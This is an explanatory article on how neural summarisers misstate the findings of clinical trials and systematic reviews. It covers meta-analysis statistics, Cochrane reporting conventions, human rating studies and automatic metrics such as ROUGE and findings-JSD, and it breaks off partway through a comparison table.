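# How Neural Summarisers Misreport the Findings of Clinical Trials, and How the Errors Are Measured

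## What does it mean to report a clinical finding correctly?

Neural summarisers are language models that write a short new text from one or more longer ones. Since about 2020, researchers have tried them on reports of clinical trials, hoping to get the few sentences that a doctor or patient most wants: whether a treatment works, for whom, and how far to trust the answer. Experts usually write those sentences at the end of a systematic review, a study that gathers and appraises all trials on one clinical question by a stated method. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a review takes 67 weeks on average. *Generating (Factual?) Narrative Summaries of RCTs* (Wallace, Saha and colleagues, 2020) points out that some clinical questions have no review and that existing reviews are often out of date. These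 delays and gaps make a program that could summarise trials on demand appealing. Tools that help with parts of this work, such as Elicit and OpenEvidence, are already on the market.

The models' summaries are fluent and mostly on topic, but they can still be wrong about the finding. A generated conclusion may attribute a benefit to a treatment when the trials do not show one, present a benefit as a harm, or leave out the reviewers' doubt. Spotting these errors requires knowing what a correct report would contain, which takes a little statistics.

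### One trial

A randomised controlled trial assigns patients at random to a treatment group or a comparison group, then compares the groups' outcomes. In an invented example, researchers give a new tablet to 350 adults with heart failure and a placebo to 350 others. Within a year, 63 of the patients on the tablet (18 per cent) and 81 of those on the placebo (23 per cent) go into hospital.

The risk ratio is the second risk divided by the first, here 0.78. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 means fewer admissions with the tablet. Statisticians typically analyse ratios on a logarithmic scale (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024, *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*), where a halving and a doubling of risk are equally far from zero. The logarithm of 0.78 is about -0.25, and with these patient numbers its standard error is 0.15. The standard error measures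 how much the estimate would vary if the researchers repeated the trial many times.

Those two numbers give the 95% confidence interval. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of -0.25 and converting back gives risk ratios from 0.58 to 1.04, so the trial is compatible with both a 42 per cent cut in admissions and a 4 per cent rise. Strictly, the 95% means that if researchers repeated the study endlessly, 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated would contain the true effect, provided that the assumptions behind the calculation hold. The open textbook *Fundamental Statistics* warns that this does not give a 95 per cent chance that the truth lies inside any particular interval.

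The p-value gives only the probability that, if the tablet did nothing, chance alone would produce a result at least this far from no effect, in either direction. Here that probability is about one in ten (p = 0.10). By convention a result counts as statistically significant when p is below 0.05, so the researchers will probably write in their abstract that they found no significant difference.

### Two trials

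Suppose a second team runs the same trial and gets the same numbers. Both published abstracts report no significant difference, and a reader could easily but mistakenly conclude that the tablet has failed twice.

A meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of several trials' results into one estimate, leads to a different answer. Most methods are variations on a weighted average, as Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, explain. The commonest kind, the inverse-variance method, weights each trial by one over the square of its standard error, so that precise trials count for more:

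pooled estimate = Σ(Yᵢ / SEᵢ²) / Σ(1 / SEᵢ²)

where Yᵢ is the estimate from trial i and SEᵢ its standard error. Each trial here has a weight of 1 / 0.15², or 44.4. Because both estimates are -0.25, their average is -0.25 too. What changes is the precision. The pooled standard error is one over the square root of the summed weights, 1 / √88.9, which comes to 0.106.

| | Log risk ratio | Standard error | Risk ratio | 95% interval | p |
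|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | -0.25 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.58 to 1.04 | 0.10 |
| Trial 2 | -0.25 | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.58 to 1.04 | 0.10 |
| Pooled | -0.25 | 0.106 | 0.78 | 0.63 to 0.96 | 0.02 |

Two non-significant trials make one significant result. There is no trick in this: the estimated effect is the same as before, and twice as many patients stand behind it. (Real trials seldom agree so neatly. Where their results differ by more than chance would explain, reviewers often use a random-effects model, which allows the true effect to vary from trial to trial. With identical estimates the usual versions of both models give the same answer.)

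The reader who tallied the abstracts was vote counting, that is, judging a treatment by how many trials had significant results. McKenzie and Brennan (2024), in *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, call this "unacceptable" because it counts a trial too small to rule out a worthwhile benefit as a vote against the treatment. They also cite Hedges and Vevea's result that, unless the trials are large and the effect is at least moderate, adding more trials makes vote counting less likely to detect a real effect.

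For example, if the tablet's true effect is exactly what the two trials estimated, a trial of this size has about a 38 per cent chance of producing a significant result. The chance that most trials do so is about one in three with three such trials and about one in a hundred with 101, even though the pooled estimate from 101 trials would clearly show the benefit.

McKenzie and Brennan accept a different kind of count as a fallback when trial reports give too little data to pool. It ignores significance and compares how many estimates point towards benefit with how many point towards harm. Both estimates for the tablet point towards benefit. This result is not misleading, but two trials are far too few to settle anything this way, and the count does not measure the size of the effect.

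### Significance, size and certainty

A statistically significant result can be trivially small or rest on bad trials, so reviewers report the size of an effect separately and grade how reliable the estimate is.

The size of an effect can be reported in relative or absolute terms. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, give the example of a treatment with a risk ratio of 0.75. It prevents 20 events per hundred patients when their risk is 80 per cent, but five per hundred when their risk is 20 per cent. The invented tablet spares about five adults in every hundred a hospital admission over a year. Among people with a yearly risk of 2 per cent, the same risk ratio would spare fewer than one in two hundred.

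Most reviewers rate reliability with GRADE, a system adopted by over a hundred organisations, including the World Health Organization. It grades the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers lower the grade of evidence from randomised trials for flaws in how the trials were run (risk of bias), unexplained disagreement between results (inconsistency), patients or outcomes that differ from those in the question (indirectness), wide confidence intervals (imprecision), and signs that unfavourable results went unpublished (publication bias). They grade each outcome separately, so the evidence for a treatment can be high-certainty for one outcome and low-certainty for another.

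The worked tables in Schünemann and colleagues' chapter show that a finding's statistical significance does not determine its size or the certainty of the evidence. In a table on compression stockings for long flights, passengers who wore them scored 4.7 points lower on a ten-point swelling scale, with an interval from 4.5 to 4.9. The effect was large and clearly significant, yet the reviewers graded the certainty low because the swelling measure had not been validated and the measurement was not blinded. For clots in surface veins, the risk ratio was 0.45, with an interval from 0.18 to 1.13. This result was not significant, but its certainty was graded moderate, one grade higher than for swelling. In a second table, on probiotics for children taking antibiotics, the probiotic shortened diarrhoea by 0.6 days, with an interval from 0.02 to 1.18 days. The result was just significant, but the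 reviewers did not think a reduction of 0.02 days, about half an hour, would matter to a patient.

### The case against the 0.05 line

Many statisticians would like to drop the word "significant" because the cut-off is arbitrary. P-values of 0.049 and 0.051 are practically the same evidence, yet the cut-off makes one result a success and the other a failure. The p-value is also not the probability that the treatment does nothing, since the calculation starts by assuming that it does nothing. The calculation also assumes that the trial was sound. If half the patients dropped out, or the researchers chose their outcome after seeing the data, a p-value of 0.01 may mean very little. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to misreadings of this kind.

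Some reviewers have acted on the criticism. Cochrane EPOC, a group that reviews ways of organising health care, advises authors in *Results should not be reported as statistically significant or statistically non-significant* (2013) to avoid both terms and stand-ins such as "borderline significant". It recommends giving the estimate and its interval where possible, and describing the effect in plain language according to its size and the quality of the evidence.

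A threshold still has some advantages. If researchers fix it in advance and the trial is sound, it limits how often they will announce an effect for a treatment that has none, and it stops them from talking up a disappointing result afterwards. Someone who has to approve or refuse a drug also needs a cutoff. These are good reasons to use a threshold for making a decision, but much weaker reasons to describe a body of evidence as a yes or a no, as a written conclusion does when it says only that a result was "significant".

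Review authors have been slow to follow the critics. *Beyond Statistical Significance*, a study of Cochrane reviews published between 2017 and 2022, found that they rarely gave nuanced readings of non-significant results. This affects research on summarisers, which treats such human-written conclusions as the standard. Wallace and colleagues, for example, built an automatic check that sorts findings only into "significant difference" and "no significant difference". A summary that passes such a check may still misstate the size of the effect or its certainty.

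### What review authors write

Most of the human-written conclusions in this research come from Cochrane, an international non-profit organisation whose volunteers write systematic reviews to a common format. The abstract of each review has a section headed "Authors' conclusions". *Reporting the review* (Cumpston, Lasserson and colleagues, 2026), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook, divides these conclusions into implications for practice and implications for research.

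In the part on practice, reviewers interpret the evidence as unambiguously as the data allow, so that it can inform a decision. They must not tell doctors what to do, because the right choice depends on circumstances that the reviewers cannot know. In the part on research, they should name the actual gaps. According to the chapter, a bare "More research is needed" is of little use.

The handbook also lets authors signal the grade of certainty with a fixed vocabulary, using "probably" for moderate-certainty evidence and "may" for low. It rules out phrases such as "the majority of studies found a positive effect", because they amount to unintended vote counting. Authors must also not confuse "no evidence of an effect" with "evidence of no effect". If the interval includes 1, they may claim that a treatment makes no difference only if the interval is also narrow enough to exclude any worthwhile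 difference. Otherwise they should report the estimate as observed and state how uncertain it is. In the probiotics table, for example, the risk ratio for diarrhoea in children over five was 0.81, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.21, and the reviewers wrote that probiotics "may decrease" it. Cochrane Kidney and Transplant's *Reporting results in CKT reviews* (2017) similarly requires the wording of kidney reviews to reflect both the size of the effect and the certainty of the evidence, and says that similar results should be described in similar words.

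Suppose many patients dropped out of both tablet trials, so the reviewers grade the evidence as moderate. A correct conclusion would then be "The tablet probably reduces hospital admissions in adults with heart failure." Neither trial's abstract contains anything close to that sentence, because the benefit appears only when the results are pooled and "probably" reflects the reviewers' own judgement of the trials.

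This is why the conclusions are more than a digest of abstracts. Wallace and colleagues call them "critical" summaries because the review authors have to weigh the strengths and weaknesses of each trial, give the most space to the best evidence, and see through spin, the wording trial authors use to make a treatment look better than its results warrant. The review authors may also have data that no abstract contains, from trial registers or letters to the researchers. They have to account for every outcome they planned to examine, including those that no trial measured.

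### What a summariser does with the same trials

Older programs for condensing medical papers were mostly extractive, meaning that they copied selected sentences from the source. An abstractive summariser writes new sentences by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from the source documents and the text it has already written. Summarising trials calls for an abstractive summariser because the sentence a reader needs may not appear in any of the sources, but a summariser that writes new sentences can also write false ones.

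Wallace and colleagues used BART, a model its developers had trained to restore deliberately damaged text. They then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on examples of the task. Each example paired the titles and abstracts of the trials in one Cochrane review with the conclusions its reviewers wrote. The team had 4,528 reviews and used 3,619 for training. On average, a review covered ten trials, with abstracts of about 245 words each, and its conclusions ran to about 75 words. Training on these pairs teaches a model what a Cochrane conclusion looks like, but may not teach it how to draw the right conclusion from the abstracts.

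A prompted large language model needs no such examples. Its developers have already trained it on a vast range of text, and the user describes the task. Polzak and colleagues prompted 24 models with between 7 billion and 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They gave each model the relevant trial reports and a question about one outcome, and asked for a rationale followed by an answer. In a second version, they also told the model to summarise each study's design and population and to grade its evidence. Making a change like that to a fine-tuned model like BART would normally require new training data.

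The paper by Wallace and colleagues includes a human-written and a generated conclusion on inhaled antibiotics for cystic fibrosis. The human authors concluded that the treatment "probably improves lung function and reduces exacerbation rate", that they could not pool the trials to estimate by how much, and that the best evidence was for one drug, tobramycin. The generated version describes inhaled antibiotics as effective against a particular lung infection in these patients and includes two calls for further trials. It is readable, but it omits "probably" and tobramycin, and it no longer describes the benefit as better lung function or fewer flare-ups.

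### Six ways to get it wrong

The tablet example can illustrate the main kinds of error if we add one more outcome. Suppose the pooled risk ratio for death is 0.95, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.28. The trial results are then compatible with anything from 30 per cent fewer deaths to 28 per cent more.

| Error | What the evidence supports | Faulty sentence |
|---|---|---|
| False significance | Effect on deaths unclear | "The tablet reduces deaths in adults with heart failure." |
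| Missed significance | Fewer admissions, pooled interval 0.63 to 0.96 | "Trials show no significant difference in hospital admissions." |
| Inversion | Fewer admissions | "Patients taking the tablet went into hospital more often." |
| Lost uncertainty | Fewer admissions, moderate certainty | "The tablet reduces hospital admissions in adults with heart failure." |
| "No evidence of an effect" turned into "evidence of no effect" | Effect on deaths unclear | "The tablet has no effect on deaths." |
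| Finding stretched to other patients | Trials in adults with heart failure only | "The tablet probably reduces hospital admissions in people with heart disease." |

False significance and lost uncertainty both overstate a finding, and extending a finding to patients who were not studied usually does too. Missed significance is the mistake made in vote counting. It is easy to make from abstracts alone, because each of the two abstracts is accurate about its own trial. The two faulty sentences about deaths contradict each other, although both are based on the same interval. Both could be corrected by saying that the trials do not settle the question.

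Lost uncertainty may be the hardest of the six errors to catch, though it seems the mildest. The treatment, the patients and the direction of the effect are all correct, so only a reader who knows how the reviewers graded the evidence would notice the missing "probably". Anyone who checks a single trial can see an inversion.

A test whose only answers are "works" and "does not work" misses most of these distinctions. Polzak and colleagues allow five answers: the outcome is higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect is uncertain, or the data are insufficient. They use "uncertain effect" when the reviewers ran an analysis but could not draw a definite conclusion from it, and "insufficient data" when the reviewers stated that no study had examined the question, or that none had enough data to analyse. Under this scheme, the tablet's effect on deaths is uncertain, and a model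 that answers "no difference" gets no credit.

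## How often did human readers find the conclusions wrong?

Between 2020 and 2022, several teams compared generated conclusions with reference summaries, the conclusions that the review authors had written. The summarisers were fine-tuned models such as BART, much weaker than the large language models that followed, so their error rates are out of date. The comparisons are still useful because they established the kinds of error that people look for and showed that two careful readers often disagree about whether a summary is correct.

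### One doctor, 500 summaries

Wallace and colleagues compared five versions of BART. For the simplest, called XSUM, they took a model that could already summarise news articles and fine-tuned it on the Cochrane reviews. They gave the other four extra training on full reports of trials, and for three of those they also marked up or reordered the abstracts. Each version then wrote conclusions for the same 100 reviews, none of which was in the training data.

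A freelance doctor hired through Upwork rated all 500 conclusions in random order, without knowing which version had produced each one. The first page of the rating form showed only the generated conclusion. The doctor scored how well it fitted the review's title on a three-point scale, and how coherent and readable it was on a five-point scale. On the second page, using the reference summary, the doctor recorded the direction of the reviewers' finding and rated how closely the generated conclusion agreed with it, again on a five-point scale.

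| Version of BART | On topic (3 out of 3) | Readable (4 or 5 out of 5) | Agrees with the reference (4 or 5 out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM | 96 | 90 | 40 |
| Extra training on trial reports | 98 | 97 | 34 |
| The same, with key passages marked | 98 | 96 | 54 |
| The same, with large, sound trials first | 96 | 93 | 46 |
| The same, with both changes | 93 | 88 | 47 |

Of the 500 conclusions, 464 were readable but only 221 agreed with the reference. More than half of the readable ones therefore did not agree with it, so readability was not a reliable sign of accuracy.

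In the figure of 40 out of 100 for XSUM, a score of 3, the middle of the scale, counted as a failure to agree, so the other 60 conclusions were not all plainly false. With a sample of 100, the 95% interval around 40 per cent runs from about 30 to 50. BART could take in at most 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), less than half the length of ten average abstracts, while the reviewers could read the full reports. Some of the mismatches were probably unavoidable for any summariser given only that much text.

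### When "insufficient evidence" became a benefit

DeYoung, Beltagy and colleagues (2021), in *MS²*, sorted the errors in conclusions by type, which a score out of five does not show. Their dataset, with 20,000 reviews covering 470,000 studies, is much larger than the Cochrane one. It is also more mixed, because the reviews come from across the biomedical literature and many of the studies are observational rather than randomised. The team used a classifier to pick out the sentences in each review's abstract that state the overall finding, then checked all 4,519 of its choices in the test set and corrected about a quarter.

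Their summariser, another BART model, received the review's background statement and up to 25 study abstracts. The team drew 150 reviews at random from the test set and labelled the effect direction in both the reference and the generated summary. "Increases" meant that the treatment had a positive effect on the outcome, "decreases" meant a negative effect, and "no change" meant no effect or no difference from the comparison. The team added a label for insufficient evidence and another for text that was garbled, off topic or did not indicate whether the treatment worked. They dropped 17 reviews whose reference summary did not address efficacy, which left 133.

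| Generated summary | Reference: increases | Reference: no change | Reference: decreases | Reference: insufficient evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Increases | 56 | 3 | 1 | 19 | 79 |
| No change | 13 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 25 |
| Decreases | 0 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Insufficient evidence | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| No usable finding | 8 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Total | 82 | 5 | 7 | 39 | 133 |

A table like this is called a confusion matrix. Each column covers the references with one kind of finding and shows what the summariser reported for them. The matches are 56, 1, 5 and 5, which add up to 67 of 133, or about half. A program that wrote "the treatment works" every time would have done better, matching 62 per cent of the references, because 82 of them reported a benefit.

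The most serious problem is in the column for insufficient evidence. The reviewers had judged the evidence inconclusive in 39 cases, and the summariser preserved that judgement in five. It reported a benefit in 19 cases and a harm in two. In another ten it reported no change, which treats a lack of evidence for an effect as evidence that there is none.

A doctor using such a system would see only the generated text, so the top row matters more to them than any column. The summariser reported a benefit 79 times, and in 23 of those cases, nearly three in ten, the reference did not support it. Outright inversion was rare by comparison. One harm became a benefit, and no benefit became a harm. (Only five references reported no change, too few to say how the summariser handles them.)

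A summary counted as a match in this table can still overstate the evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the reviewers found "initial evidence supporting the effectiveness of some physical interventions" for people with spinal cord injury. The generated summary said that physical interventions are effective in improving muscle strength and function in the short term. Both texts report a benefit, so they would match on direction, even though the summary omits "initial" and "some".

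Another review's conclusion does not fit a single label because its direction depends on the comparison. The reviewers found moderate evidence that acupuncture for low back pain works better than no treatment in the short term, and strong evidence that it works no better than sham acupuncture. The generated summary mentioned neither comparison and called the evidence insufficient in one sentence and limited in the next.

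DeYoung and colleagues concluded that putting such a system into use would be premature, since it was likely to produce plausible but false summaries.

### Errors in the patients, the treatment and the outcome

A summary can also give the right direction of effect for the wrong question. Otmakhova, Verspoor and colleagues (2022), in *M3*, checked for this using reviews of three eye conditions: glaucoma, age-related macular degeneration and diabetic macular oedema. They ran DeYoung and colleagues' summariser on the abstracts of the studies in each review and compared 50 of its summaries with the reviewers' conclusions.

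The readers checked whether each summary named the same patients, treatment, comparison and outcome as the reference (the PICO elements, for population, intervention, comparator and outcome). They also checked the direction of the effect and the strength of the claim. The direction was right in 44 per cent of the 50 summaries and the strength in 48 per cent, but the PICO elements matched in only 12 per cent. One summary was right on all three counts, and nine were wrong on all three.

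The figure for direction is close to the one in half that DeYoung and colleagues found, which is some reassurance that neither was a fluke. But this test was harsher, because the team left out the background statement that the summariser had always had in training. *The patient is more dead than alive* (2022), an earlier error analysis by the same team, had rated the summariser's output for fluency, PICO elements, direction and strength, and had found that it relied heavily on the background statement and tended to copy from it. Even with shorter input, limited to the statements from each study that bore on the finding in question, the summariser was fully right in only 14 per cent of cases.

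The team also tried nine other models on these short inputs, with 30 summaries from each. The four that had been fine-tuned on Cochrane reviews made a different mistake from the one in the confusion matrix. Between 60 and 87 per cent of their summaries made no claim and mostly said that there was not enough evidence, although most of the references reported a definite finding. Some of this text had nothing to do with the studies. For trials of injections for an eye disease, one model's summary said there was no evidence for a benefit "in the provision of high-speed Internet access", and another's was about stroke.

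When the Cochrane-trained models stated a direction of effect, most were right more than half the time, and one was right every time. This evidence is weak because it rests on a handful of summaries per model. Summarisers could err towards caution as well as towards benefit. Counting only false claims of benefit would have made these models look safe, when in fact they had mostly stopped reporting findings.

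Primera, a model designed to summarise several documents at once, scored best in this comparison in its version without Cochrane training. That version was right on all three counts in 37 per cent of its summaries. Most of its output was whole sentences copied from the studies, which works only when the studies agree, because copying does not reconcile conflicting findings.

### How far the readers can be relied on

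All of these figures depend on the people doing the rating. Raters who guess will agree some of the time, so researchers usually correct for chance with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two of DeYoung and colleagues' annotators labelled the same 50 reviews and chose the same label 86 per cent of the time. Chance would have produced about 42 per cent agreement, so kappa was 0.76. Kappa between the summariser and the reference, calculated from the confusion matrix, was only 0.17. The annotators agreed with each other about the directions far more than the summariser agreed with the reference, so unclear labels cannot explain most of its errors.

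Wallace and colleagues had more trouble finding a reliable rater. Iain Marshall, a co-author and a doctor with long experience of evidence-based medicine, first rated 50 summaries covering ten reviews. The team then gave the same summaries to three candidate raters with medical training. Two of them gave high scores to every summary, including those that directly contradicted the reference, so the team rejected them. The third became the main rater and agreed with Marshall on factual accuracy with a kappa of 0.535, which the team considered reasonable.

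Later, Marshall rated the summaries for ten more reviews as a check. He and the hired doctor gave the same score for relevance 80 per cent of the time and for readability 68 per cent of the time. Their agreement on factual accuracy was hardly better than chance (kappa = 0.04).

Kappa was only 0.04 partly because Marshall was more lenient, by an average of 1.62 points on the five-point scale. This weighted kappa compares the average gap between the raters' scores for the same summary with the average gap when their scores are paired at random. Suppose one rater gives three summaries 1, 2 and 3, and another gives them 3, 4 and 5. They rank the summaries identically, but the average gap is two points whether the scores are matched by summary or paired at random, so weighted kappa is zero. Two raters can therefore see the same differences between summaries and still have a kappa of 0.04 because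 one is more lenient. In the study, both doctors ranked the five versions of BART in broadly the same order.

One kind of conclusion explains the rest of the disagreement. Marshall reviewed every summary on which the two scores differed by two points or more, still without knowing which version had written it. The most common dispute was over references that combined a lack of reliable evidence with a hint of possible benefit. For the tablet in the heart failure example, such a reference might read: "The trials are too few and too flawed to show whether the tablet prevents deaths, although there may be a small benefit." If the generated summary mentions only the lack of reliable evidence, one rater may give it full marks for conveying the state of the evidence, while another takes off two or three points for omitting the possible benefit. The rating form had no instruction for scoring this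 kind of omission.

Marshall judged most of these disagreements to be reasonable differences of opinion. That is plausible, though an outsider's verdict would have carried more weight, since he was one of the raters who disagreed. The ranking of the five versions is fairly reliable because both doctors broadly agreed on it. The figure of 40 out of 100 is much less reliable, because the share of conclusions that passed could have been considerably higher with Marshall as the main rater.

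### Agreement question by question

Wallace and colleagues suggested that future raters should judge the strength of the evidence separately from the direction of the finding. *Overview of MSLR2022* (Wang, DeYoung and Wallace, 2022) describes a contest for summarisers that put this into practice. The contest used both the Cochrane and the MS² data, and its rating scheme was built on the error categories from *The patient is more dead than alive*.

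*Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues, 2023) then applied the scheme to about 600 summaries that six systems generated from Cochrane reviews. Two annotators with undergraduate training in biomedicine answered eight questions about each summary. Both annotators rated 70 of the summaries, which let the team measure agreement on each question.

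| Question | Kappa | Same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the generated summary fluent? | 0.52 | 87% |
| Same population as the reference? | 0.33 | 56% |
| Same intervention? | 0.60 | 77% |
| Same outcome? | 0.24 | 36% |
| Effect direction in the reference | 0.85 | 90% |
| Effect direction in the generated summary | 0.78 | 90% |
| Strength of claim in the reference | 0.30 | 54% |
| Strength of claim in the generated summary | 0.77 | 90% |

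Two people could reliably identify the direction of a finding from either kind of text. Strength was easy to identify in the generated summaries but hard in the human ones, probably because the two are written so differently. The summarisers relied on stock phrases that are easy to label, such as "there is insufficient evidence to support the use", which appeared in 65 per cent of one system's summaries. Review authors hedge in many ways and often make several claims of different strengths in one paragraph, so an annotator who has to pick a single strength for the whole paragraph must first decide which claim to base it on.

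Results from M3 support this reading. Three volunteers labelled 40 conclusions, each reduced to a single claim with its patients, treatment, comparison and outcome already filled in. Agreement was high for direction (kappa 0.81) and slightly higher for strength (0.85). These figures are not strictly comparable with Wang and colleagues' 0.30, because they use a version of kappa for more than two raters and the conclusions all concerned eye disease. But the gap is too wide for the choice of statistic to explain. Readers seem able to judge the strength of a claim once it has been identified for them.

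The low agreement on outcomes probably has a similar cause, since a reference may mention several outcomes and a summary only some of them. Wang and colleagues note that most disagreements on the questions with weaker agreement were between neighbouring answers, such as "yes" and "partially". This explains little of the disagreement on outcomes, where agreement rose only from 36 to 44 per cent when they merged those two answers.

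In the same study, five people compared pairs of summaries and chose the one that more accurately reflected the reference, without separate questions for each aspect of quality. All five were familiar with biomedical language processing, but only one had biomedical training. The system that came second in this vote had the most fluent summaries but was last of the six for both direction and strength of claim. The system with the best scores on direction and strength came fourth. Individual raters also seemed to care about different things. One rater's ranking was close to the ranking by fluency, while those of two others matched the results of hardly any of the separate questions. There were only six systems, and their order shifted somewhat when the team resampled the votes, but a general question about accuracy clearly did not get people to check the finding first.

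### What a rating form should ask

These results suggest using a rating form with a separate entry for each claim. Before rating begins, someone should list each claim in the reference with its patients, treatment, comparison and outcome. The acupuncture review would then have two entries, one comparing acupuncture with no treatment and one comparing it with sham acupuncture, and a rater could mark which of them the summary covers.

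For each claim, the rater should label direction and strength separately in each text, as Wang and colleagues' annotators did, rather than score how well the two texts agree. Take the cautious conclusion about the tablet and deaths again:

| | Reference | Generated summary |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Fewer deaths | None stated |
| Strength | Weak | Not enough evidence |

Two raters could fill in this table identically and still disagree about how bad the omission is. The researchers can decide that instead, by setting one penalty in advance and applying it to every summary. Readers of the study who find that penalty too lenient can apply a different one, which they cannot do with a score out of five.

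The answer options need as much thought as the questions. Wang and colleagues' form offered "positive effect", "no effect", "negative effect" and "no effect direction is specified", and covered insufficient evidence only in the question on strength. A hurried rater could mark "there is insufficient evidence that the tablet prevents deaths" as "no effect", which is the error the form is meant to catch. The instructions should include an example to prevent this. For the question on strength, Cochrane's "probably" and "may" can often serve as the scale.

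Raters need testing too, since Wallace and colleagues found their two unsuitable candidates only because they had Marshall's scores for comparison. One simple test is to include a few summaries with the direction deliberately reversed and check which raters notice. A second rater should also score a decent share of the main sample, because the drop from 0.535 to 0.04 shows that a good result on ten reviews guarantees little.

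All this slows down rating, which was already expensive. Wallace and colleagues spent nearly $2,000 on ratings for 100 reviews, with one main rater and four questions per summary. A team that wants to test a new version of its summariser every week cannot pay that much each time, so researchers have also tried using programs to check the findings.

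## Can a program tell whether a text reports a significant result?

The cheapest automatic check counts the words that a generated summary shares with the reference. The usual score of this kind is ROUGE. Its simplest version, ROUGE-1, compares single words and ignores their order. Precision is the share of the generated text's words that also appear in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that also appear in the generated text, and F1 combines the two:

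F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Take "Treatment A was effective for pain" as the reference.

| Generated sentence | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Treatment A was not effective for pain" | 6/7 | 6/6 | 0.92 |
| "Pain fell in patients given A" | 2/6 | 2/6 | 0.33 |

The first sentence contradicts the reference but gets nearly full marks, while the second agrees with it but scores 0.33. ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest series of shared words in the same order, gives 0.92 for the first and 0.17 for the second. In a 75-word conclusion, a single "not" would affect the score even less.

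Wallace and colleagues checked whether ROUGE-L predicted their doctor's ratings of factual accuracy. Higher scores went with slightly better ratings, but the relationship was not significant (p ≈ 0.18). Their five versions of BART had almost the same ROUGE-L scores, between 0.263 and 0.268, although the number of conclusions that agreed with the reference ranged from 34 to 54 out of 100.

BERTScore, a later measure, gives credit for synonyms because it compares numerical representations of words, but it has the same weakness. In *MedMeta*, Ha, Favre and Portet (2026) reversed the findings in the abstracts of published studies and had seven language models write conclusions from them. Depending on the model, these false conclusions had an average BERTScore between 0.840 and 0.845, while conclusions from the true abstracts averaged between 0.835 and 0.855. For five of the seven models, the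 false conclusions scored slightly higher, though by less than the margin of error.

### Finding the sentence, then labelling it

A better check has to identify the result a text reports. *Inferring Which Medical Treatments Work from Reports of Clinical Trials* (Lehman, DeYoung and colleagues, 2019) defined a task for this, called evidence inference. A model receives the report of a randomised controlled trial and a prompt naming a treatment, a comparison and an outcome. It must decide whether the treatment significantly increased the outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference.

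The prompt is necessary because one trial can have several findings. In an example from the paper, infliximab made no significant difference to period pain compared with a placebo, but patients who received it took significantly more painkillers. A program that looked only for encouraging words such as "improved" would often pick out the wrong result.

*Evidence Inference 2.0* (DeYoung, Lehman and colleagues, 2020) expanded the data to 12,616 prompts from 3,346 articles. Doctors wrote the prompts, answered them and marked the passages that supported their answers. Other doctors then checked the new material and judged 90 per cent of the answers correct.

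The team's classifier has two parts, both built on a small language model that had already learned from scientific papers:

1. The first part splits the article into sentences and scores each one for how likely it is to contain the evidence. It learned to do this by comparing sentences that the doctors had marked with randomly chosen ones.
2. The second part takes the highest-scoring sentence, together with the prompt, and gives a probability for each of the three answers.

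The classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.780. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for the three labels, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. Precision and recall here refer to labels instead of words. The score rose to 0.851 when the team supplied the passage that the doctors had marked, so picking the wrong sentence accounts for about a third of the gap between 0.780 and a perfect score. A classifier given only the prompt, without the article, scored 0.511.

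| Doctors' label | Classifier: decrease | Classifier: no difference | Classifier: increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significant decrease | 68% | 15% | 16% |
| No significant difference | 6% | 84% | 10% |
| Significant increase | 9% | 11% | 81% |

The top right cell is the most worrying for a tool meant to catch inversions, because the classifier itself labelled about one in six significant decreases as increases.

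### Two scores for comparing findings

Wallace and colleagues turned this kind of significance classifier into a score for summaries, which they called findings-JSD. They merged increases and decreases into one label, leaving "significant difference" and "no significant difference". The classifier finds the main finding in the reference and in the generated summary, and gives each text a pair of probabilities, P and Q. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them, which measures how far each pair lies from their midpoint, M:

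M = (P + Q) / 2

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / mₖ) + ½ Σ qₖ ln(qₖ / mₖ)

Suppose the classifier gives the reference a 0.9 probability of reporting a significant difference and a 0.1 probability of reporting none, while the generated summary gets 0.3 and 0.7. The midpoint is (0.6, 0.4), and the two sums are:

0.9 ln(0.9 / 0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1 / 0.4) = 0.226

0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.6) + 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.4) = 0.184

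Their average is 0.205 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The square root of the divergence is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is about 0.45 here. Both measures are zero when the two pairs of probabilities are identical.

DeYoung and colleagues changed the score for their *MS²* dataset. Their version, Delta-EI, keeps increases and decreases apart and compares more than the main finding. An automatic tagger lists the I treatments and J outcomes in a review, and the classifier gives three probabilities for every possible pair of treatment and outcome. Delta-EI is the average distance over all the pairs:

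ΔEI = (1 / IJ) Σᵢ Σⱼ √JSD(Pᵢⱼ, Qᵢⱼ)

(The paper calls Delta-EI an average but prints the formula without the division by IJ. A plain sum would penalise reviews simply for covering more treatments and outcomes.)

The distance for a pair is at most 0.83, which it reaches when the two summaries disagree completely. Suppose the reference has probabilities (1, 0, 0) and the generated summary has (0, 1, 0). The midpoint is (½, ½, 0), and each of the two sums is ln 2. Their average is therefore also ln 2, and its square root is 0.83. With base-2 logarithms, the maximum would be 1. A review in which half the pairs agree perfectly and half disagree completely scores 0.42.

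| | findings-JSD | Delta-EI |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | Significant difference, no significant difference | Increases, decreases, no change |
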